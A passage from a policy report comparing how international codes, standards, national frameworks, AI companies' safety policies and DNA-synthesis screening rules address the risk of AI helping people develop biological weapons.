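| Chinese framework, September 2025 | Loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Mainly developers and service providers | No threshold | Nobody directly |

### The G7 code

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of seven large, wealthy democracies, and the EU also takes part. Its leaders welcomed the code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Under the first of the code's eleven actions, organisations "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate". Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is listed first, with the example that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for the "development, design acquisition, or use" of weapons, "including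 for non-state actors".

EU lawmakers evidently borrowed this passage for recital 110 of the AI Act. The recital's wording on CBRN is almost identical to the G7's, and both texts seem to be missing a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The G7 code is therefore probably one of the "international approaches" that the recital mentions without naming.

The G7 passage is broader than the one ministers agreed in Seoul, because the word "including" means it also covers help for a government's weapons programme. But "barriers to entry" mainly describes beginners becoming capable. A biological design tool that let an expert make a more dangerous weapon would not obviously lower a barrier to entry, although the phrase is only an example and a careful company could consider other risks too.

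The code is fairly specific about testing. Organisations should use both their own testers and independent ones, work in secure environments, and test at several points, particularly before release. They should publish a report on each significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This would be useful if the same person tried one company's chatbot after another.

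The code gives much less guidance on what should follow a bad test result. Testing should help ensure that systems don't pose "unreasonable risks", a term the G7 left undefined. Under a stricter sentence in the introduction, organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "facilitate terrorism". A company whose chatbot had helped a terrorist grow a pathogen could still argue that it had complied, because the sentence concerns how the company deployed the chatbot, and it had deployed it to help people with their work.

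### What companies report

The G7 governments promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. The OECD took on this work and launched a reporting framework in February 2025. An organisation fills in a questionnaire and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, left out the code's list of risks. The first question was how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", with an empty box for the answer. The form didn't mention CBRN, biology or weapons, so a company could answer every question fully without disclosing whether it had ever tested a model for biological misuse.

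Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question by referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and it answers most of the others the same way. The text never mentions biological risk. That omission reflects the form more than the company, because Anthropic released a model with additional safeguards against biological misuse about five weeks later.

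OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day, directly answers the first question. It says the company tracks several categories of risk under its Preparedness Framework and requires safeguards for models with "High" capability. Biology is one of those categories, and the framework describes what counts as High. But to compare the two companies on biological risk, a reader would have to leave the reporting website and read their separate policies.

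The OECD's early summary of the first 19 reports, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, doesn't help with the comparison either. It notes that larger companies often focus on systemic risks, "such as societal bias or large-scale misuse", but doesn't break down large-scale misuse. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The respondents included telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions as well as the big AI developers (OECD, 2025). Many of them would have had nothing to report on pathogens, which partly explains why the questions were so general.

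In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version designed to attract smaller firms and companies that only use AI. More than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it, according to OECD (2026). Participants in the first round had suggested structured answers, so many of the questions now have tick-boxes, and one of the boxes mentions CBRN.

The first question of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a box that respondents can tick to indicate that they define extra safety measures for "specific dangerous capability thresholds". Its examples are CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, advanced autonomy "or other capabilities". A company with a threshold for cyberattacks and none for biology could truthfully tick the box, and readers would be unable to tell. Separate boxes would solve this with almost no extra work. The form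 already recommends some questions only for certain kinds of organisation, so it could ask model developers about biology without asking telecoms companies.

The follow-up question gives companies more freedom in how they answer. It asks how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" without adequate mitigation, and a note refers them to the voluntary commitments that AI firms made in Seoul. An organisation with no formal thresholds can describe how it makes decisions instead. Another question covers whether national AI safety institutes help with testing, but not which risks they test for. The OECD's next review will draw on reports that arrived by 1 September 2026, and should show whether model developers have used these questions to discuss biology.

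### NIST's profile and its unfinished companion

NIST is a US government agency that writes technical guidance, most of which is voluntary for private companies. It published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. The profile covers 12 risks of systems that generate text, images and other content. It lists them alphabetically, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

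NIST defines this risk as "eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to such weapons or other dangerous materials. The definition covers both chatbots, which can supply information, and biological design tools, which can supply designs. NIST explicitly warns that design tools may help with design in ways that text-based models can't.

The profile cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine could provide. That was a fair summary in mid-2024, but the evidence has since changed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were about four times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet.

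The profile contains roughly 200 suggested actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses. Those for CBRN include:

- before developing a highly capable model, write a plan for testing it periodically for CBRN capabilities, and a policy for responding to the results
- set minimum thresholds and use them to decide whether to deploy a system
- prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable
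- consider the disclosure of CBRN information when setting rules for collecting and keeping data
- check that the system properly handles requests for help with illegal activities, including making weapons

A company that did all this would have a reasonable safety programme. It would write the plan before the model existed, which is much easier than inventing a rule after disappointing test results. But, as under the EU code, the company would choose its own threshold, and the profile gives no figure for uplift and no default comparison group.

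The last action on the list also works poorly for the design tools that NIST was worried about. A chatbot can recognise a request for a weapon and refuse it. Chan and colleagues explain that models trained on proteins or genomes process biological sequences without information about the user's intent, so training them to refuse makes little sense. Their developers have to rely on other controls, such as restricting access or checking the model's output.

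#### Where the two documents stand now

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but this did not withdraw the profile. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the underlying framework. The CBRN section therefore seems likely to survive if NIST revises the profile.

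The profile also has some legal weight in Texas, though the state doesn't require anyone to follow it. Under an AI law that took effect there in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complies with the profile.

NIST's other document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), covers misuse in more detail. It is a guide for developers of powerful general-purpose models on anticipating misuse, measuring the risk, deciding whether to release a model, and watching for misuse afterwards. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and puts more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This is close to the idea of uplift.

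NIST had not issued a final version by the end of 2025. Developers can still follow the draft, and its appendix would help them apply the general advice to biology. But customers and courts have less reason to hold a company to a draft, especially one from a previous administration. NIST's specific advice on biological misuse has remained in draft, and its finished document treats biology as one of 12 risks.

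### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI. Independent auditors certify organisations that meet the requirements.

The standard does not name biological weapons, pathogens or CBRN risk. Its 38 controls cover matters such as data quality and incident reporting, and an annex lists general objectives, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Its most relevant requirement is for an organisation to assess how a system's intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect people and societies. This could cover a biological attack, but the organisation decides which kinds of misuse are foreseeable.

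Fernbank, an invented company, makes a chatbot that helps laboratory staff plan experiments. Its managers understand software well but know little about biosecurity. At a workshop on possible harms, they list three: bad advice that ruins an experiment, leaks of unpublished data, and students passing off the chatbot's work as their own. They rate each risk, choose controls, record why they left some controls out, and appoint someone to review the list every year.

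The auditor checks Fernbank's records against the standard, interviews some staff and finds everything in order. Fernbank gets its certificate without anyone asking whether the chatbot would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

A well-informed auditor might ask about biological misuse, but no line in the standard puts it on the list. Adding it might not change much, because Fernbank sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could rate biological misuse as very unlikely and accept it. Fernbank could also leave the chatbot out of the audit, because an organisation decides which parts of its business the management system covers.

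Writing the standard this way makes sense because a bank and a hospital can both use it, and neither needs biological expertise to assess its customer-service software. The standard can also help a company that already takes biological risk seriously, because it requires the company to put someone in charge of the problem, keep records and revisit its decisions. Anthropic, which tests its models for biological risk under its own policy, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification.

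An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could mislead customers or officials who assume that it covers tests for biological risk. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious standard to cite, but citing it would not show how a developer handles biological risk.

#### Work that might fill the gap

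ISO's related standards are similarly general. ISO/IEC 23894 provides guidance on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing an AI system's impact, but neither contains a test for biological uplift. ISO has a standard on gene synthesis, but it is for companies that make DNA.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's 2023 request for these standards covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It also provides for standards on general-purpose models, and one of those could turn the EU code's CBRN requirements into detailed test methods. For now, companies have to rely on the code.

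A standard would be hard to write now, because standards committees work by getting experts to agree, and Chan and colleagues list "No standard capability thresholds" among the current gaps for model developers. A committee could still standardise other things, such as how to recruit beginners for an uplift trial or what to record about the internet-only group. That would at least make companies' results comparable.

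### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China published version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it with the country's computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework lists the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a separate risk.

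According to the Chinese framework, AI models learn from huge amounts of material, some of which contains basic knowledge about these weapons, and can also retrieve more. Without effective controls, extremists and terrorists might learn to design, make and use them. Ministers expressed a similar concern about non-state actors in the Seoul statement. China did not endorse that statement, so the framework is evidence that China is willing to name biological weapons as an AI risk, at least in a document it controls. American officials could also cite the framework if they want to raise the subject in the US-China dialogue.

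The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but companies in China have reason to read it because TC260 also writes the documents that officials use to assess chatbots before public release. In one of these, from February 2024, TC260 already told providers to pay attention to the possibility that people could use generative AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it did not include a biological threshold. If TC260 developed one, regulators could apply it through the existing assessments, an option the G7 lacks.

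The first version of the framework, from September 2024, addressed the weapons risk most directly by telling developers to screen their training data and exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also favoured restricting particular users and uses. Excluding data is appealing because it happens before the model is trained and doesn't depend on the model recognising a malicious request, so it can also work for biological design tools.

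Experience with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, suggests that excluding dangerous data isn't enough. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, but according to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later restored a modest amount of the missing ability by training the model further. They could do this because anyone can download and modify Evo 2. Chinese companies release many of their strongest models in the same way.

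## What AI companies have promised

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. The commitments do not mention biology, but most of the companies that went on to publish safety frameworks covered biological risk in them, and some described in detail what kind of biological help would make a model dangerous. Companies can also change the promises they write for themselves, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to hold back any model without adequate safeguards.

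### The commitments made in Seoul

The companies made their commitments on 21 May, the day before ministers agreed the statement that names biological weapons. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

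The companies' promise is much firmer than the ministers' plan to work on thresholds together. The companies also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But they did not assign anyone to check, and they can withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase the risk.

The commitments do not contain the words "biological", "weapon" or "pathogen". Their closest reference to biology is a provision that companies should align their thresholds with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". For biology, the obvious agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention. A company could infer from it that helping to make a biological weapon is intolerable, but the convention does not specify how much help from a model is too much, so companies have little to align a threshold with.

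The commitments also apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The governments' declaration at Bletchley included some narrow AI, but the companies' commitments include none, so they do not cover signatories' biological design tools, such as Google's AlphaFold.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, put the deadline at 10 February 2025. By its count, ten of the 16 companies had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

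METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes frameworks from ten of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, although xAI's was a draft. The six without a framework were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

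By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, two of them from outside the original 16. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks. Eleven cover biological misuse, even though the Seoul text does not name it as a severe risk. The exception is the Canadian company Cohere, which concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination.

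Some frameworks, including Naver's and NVIDIA's, list biological misuse but set no capability threshold. METR found such thresholds in only nine of the frameworks. The Emirati company G42 is unusual in mentioning biological design tools, though only to say that it still needs to develop measures for them.

None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16, and the UK government highlighted its participation, announcing that leading companies "including from China and the UAE" had committed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. METR's early list shows no framework for any of the three, and its December comparison also does not include them.

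The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. It added that the scoring rewards self-governance, which is less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies in China already face regulation. This caveat is reasonable because Chinese officials assess chatbots before public release, and official guidance lists biological weapons among the risks providers should consider. Still, Zhipu AI has not published a threshold for how much biological help it would consider intolerable, although it promised to.

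### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described a level of biological ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Anthropic's definitions are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's are in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR.

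| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Filters on requests and answers, vetted access for exceptions, monitoring and security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team with scientific training | Develop and use a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
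| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release, and security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process unaided | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Security and safeguards, with conditions for halting |

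Anthropic and OpenAI make similar distinctions between helping less skilled people with known weapons and helping skilled people with new ones. This roughly matches Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools, except that the companies now think a general-purpose model might do both.

The beginners these companies describe have some technical training. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background. Microsoft calls someone with that kind of education "medium-skilled", and its framework has a separate level for low-skilled people. OpenAI and Microsoft may have the same people in mind even though their labels differ, so comparing only the labels could mislead a reader.

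OpenAI also doesn't specify how many novices a model must help to reach its High threshold. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this could mean anything from 0.01% of them to all of them. Among 10,000 people with a relevant degree and bad intentions, the model could enable one more person to make a weapon, or all 10,000. The post considers biological misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could withdraw the model. This seems too optimistic, because a biological project may stay hidden until someone falls ill, and the first successful attack could be large.

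#### Compared with what?

OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of "tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its definition of novel weapons, suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a harmless laboratory task with internet search, 20 with last year's chatbot, and 22 with this year's. The new chatbot adds 2 percentage points over last year's and 12 over search alone. If a company always compared its new model with the previous one, each increase could look small while the total kept growing. A comparison with search alone measures the total increase, regardless of which other chatbots are already on the market.

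Meta's framework depends more on what rival models can do, because it bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. On an ordinary reading of that phrase, a model that gave dangerous help might not reach the threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help.

Google DeepMind's threshold, unlike the other two companies', concerns expected harm as well as ability. The company therefore has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, which is also the difficulty with the Seoul ministers' plan. OpenAI only has to find out what a novice could do with the model.

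#### A gap between advice and plans

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists the safeguards the company plans for itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

For new weapons, what Anthropic recommends to developers differs considerably from what it plans to do itself. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share ideas for detection with policymakers. Covering more uses helps if the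 existing filters are hard to defeat, but it helps less against a well-funded group that can defeat them.

### Two decisions about real models

The frameworks have affected releases. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice the kind of help the High threshold describes.

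The decision followed earlier warnings. According to METR, OpenAI had rated two of its o1 models as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It then judged that, before it added safeguards, deep research, a tool for long online investigations, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. If OpenAI had waited for a clear test result on a later, more capable agent, the model might have been in public use for months by then.

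Treating a safe model as dangerous also has drawbacks, mainly for biologists whose legitimate questions the safeguards block. These are easier to reverse than an attack, so precaution was sensible, though another company with the same results could have decided differently.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent despite its High rating. The company's framework requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so its judgement of them matters as much as its judgement of the model's ability.

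In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This meant that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon, at least without safeguards, but could not replace a leading specialist in developing a new one. Under the policy, the finding required Anthropic to keep its existing protections but not to extend them to the additional uses in the CB-2 plan.

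Claude Mythos Preview was in this position before Opus 5.5. In *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of an earlier system card gives Anthropic's verdict on that model as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed". By September, the more consequential question was whether a model had reached CB-2, a threshold Anthropic had reworded in May.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to focus on whether a model could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A model now meets it only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to complete every step from designing a weapon to disseminating it, work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

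Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the new wording does make clearer what evaluators should look for. It may also be harder for a model to meet. A model that greatly sped up most stages of an expert team's work but left one to a human specialist might have met the earlier description, but would probably not meet the current one. It is unclear whether the change affected the result for Opus 5.5.

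The policy does not require outsiders to confirm such a finding. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the company's periodic Risk Reports. Outside review is mandatory when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that had crossed only the biological thresholds would not trigger it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review. The EU code, which Anthropic has signed, is stricter here because it normally requires outside evaluators to run tests.

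### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic describes its first policies, from September 2023 onwards, as "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reached a certain level of ability, for example in biology, would need stricter safeguards. The company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise.

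Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument works in some cases. Suppose three companies each receive 1,000 dangerous biological requests a year. One blocks 99% of them and the other two each block 90%, so 210 requests get through in total. If the careful company pauses by withdrawing its model, and its users divide equally between the other two, the total rises to 300.

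But the calculation assumes that the three models are equally helpful. If the careful company's model is far more capable, the ten answers it lets through might do more harm than the 100 weaker answers its users would get elsewhere. The example also leaves out that a pause might persuade competitors or governments to act. And every company can make the same argument about the others, so if they all follow it, none of them will pause.

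Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those past the threshold for automating AI research. Broadly, such a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress.

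Under this definition, a model could reach CB-2, and so help a team develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19, without being "highly capable". Neither promise to delay would apply to it. Anthropic would still have its planned safeguards, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to do so.

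The company did add disclosure requirements. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger that remains after safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Outsiders may learn more about the risk than before but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it.

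Critics have focused on the loss of that assurance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the Future of Life Institute's July index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

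As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers also relied mainly on public documents, which may favour companies that publish a lot. They criticised Anthropic but still ranked it first, with a C+.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. That promise contains no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul document allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they publish their reasons, which it has done. On that reading, a company could drop almost any part of its Seoul promise after explaining why.

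Laws now limit this freedom somewhat. Under California's SB 53, a company can still rewrite a published promise, but breaking one has legal consequences. Anthropic's commitments under the EU code also remain in effect. Anthropic says it will meet such legal requirements through separate documents, so readers can't judge its obligations from the Responsible Scaling Policy alone.

### New Delhi and the White House

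Companies have made two more sets of joint promises since Seoul, and little in either concerns biology. At the February 2026 summit in India, leading AI companies and Indian developers agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary.

The companies' commitment on "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" is to produce evidence that helps governments make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* gives jobs as an example of a policy area. The other commitment is to test models in more languages and local contexts. A company could use such tests to check that its biological safeguards work as well in Hindi as in English, but the tests do not appear to be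 intended for that.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). None of these is specific to biology, and an auditor would look at biological testing only if the company's controls covered it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

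An outside auditor could still be useful, because the company that wants to release a model currently makes many of the hardest judgements about its biological risk, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient or whether a Claude model has reached CB-2. But an auditor would need a standard to check those judgements against, and the companies' own thresholds are too vague to provide much of one.

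### The companies' call for laws

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. They warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions, according to Semafor. Answering such questions is only part of making a weapon.

Hart (2026), reporting for The Verge on what appears to be the same appeal, describes an open letter that urges Congress to put legal duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA, rather than on AI companies. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also signed it.

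There is a good case for starting with controls on DNA orders. They apply whichever AI model a customer has used, including models that anyone can download and no company can withdraw. They also cover people who used a biological design tool, which the Seoul commitments leave out, and people who used no AI at all. But a law of this kind would not require Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI to test a model for biological risk, or to delay one that failed.

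## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can generate a genetic sequence, but the sequence is only text until someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from companies that make and ship it. Synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, before shipping. In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory.

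For about twenty years, suppliers of synthetic DNA have mostly decided for themselves whether to screen orders. In November 2026 the United States issued rules with serious penalties, but the rules apply only to people and institutions that receive federal funding for life-sciences research. The EU has proposed a law that would apply more broadly, and the UK relies on voluntary guidance.

### What a supplier checks

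In 2002, researchers made poliovirus chemically, which showed that DNA synthesis was a dual-use technology. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups had written screening software for suppliers by the mid-2000s. Many suppliers now follow a shared screening protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body.

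Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Suppliers need to check the customer because a match proves very little about an order's purpose. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus, and a supplier that refused every match would lose legitimate customers and slow useful research. But a supplier should treat the same order differently if the customer can't explain what it is for. Suppliers therefore have to judge purpose under delivery deadlines, using much the same test as the one in the Biological Weapons Convention.

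Neither check depends on which AI model the customer used, if any, because the supplier examines only the order and the customer. This makes screening especially useful when customers have used biological design tools, few of which have their own safeguards. The campaign press release *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

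A study found that AI-designed sequences can be harder for screening software to recognise, and companies updated their tools before it was published, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

#### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering each sequence from an outside company. People outside the laboratory may therefore never see what it makes. The manufacturer can vet the buyer, but this happens only once, and people the manufacturer doesn't know may use the machine for years afterwards.

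Screening can also be built into the machines that make DNA. Voluntary US government guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that manufacturers both verify their customers and have the equipment identify worrying sequences before making them. ASPR is the federal health department's office for emergency preparedness.

### The ISO standard

ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, is a standard for companies that make gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. Much of it concerns quality, such as whether the DNA matches the order. For biosecurity, it also requires companies that follow it to screen both sequences and customers.

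Like other ISO standards, this one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and an unscrupulous supplier would have little reason to adopt it.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that the United States align its rules with ISO standards as one way to extend their reach abroad. This makes sense because a supplier with customers in many countries would rather follow one procedure than several.

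One drawback of an ISO standard is that ISO normally reviews it every five years, while screening software needs updating much more often. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), a comment from an American engineering biology consortium, stresses that screening standards need regular updates. An ISO standard is probably better for making companies maintain their software than for specifying what the software should detect in a given year.

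### American policy before November 2026

The US government first published voluntary guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, called for a screening framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, as Mondaq's *The Perfect Storm Of AI-Assisted Biotech Research And Bioengineered Materials* explains.

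The 2023 order is a rare example of a government document about AI that led to a rule about biological material. The summit declarations of the same period led to no comparable rule.

OSTP announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to "encourage" suppliers to screen orders. A supplier could ignore the framework without breaking any law, but customers with federal grants, such as universities, would then have to buy their DNA elsewhere. Suppliers that took part largely vouched for their own compliance.

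The framework's requirements took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, in an order on the safety of biological research, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was due that August but arrived 15 months late.

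It is hard to tell how much force the old framework had in the meantime. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" it. But *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), written on 2 October, treated a stricter version as still due to take effect on 13 October. Under that version, suppliers would have had to start identifying sequences by what they do, as well as by what they resemble. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

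#### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on biosecurity. It recommends that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. It also proposes a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, since someone turned away by one company can try another.

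The same part called for the government to develop and maintain tests of AI models for national security risks. The plan therefore covered both the models and the physical supplies, as few of the texts discussed so far do. ARI, a group that campaigns for compulsory screening, lists the plan among several policy documents that have taken up the idea (ARI, 2026). But the plan only made recommendations to federal agencies, so suppliers had no new duties until the agencies acted.

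### The rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The policy covers both types of nucleic acid, DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the fullest account of its terms.

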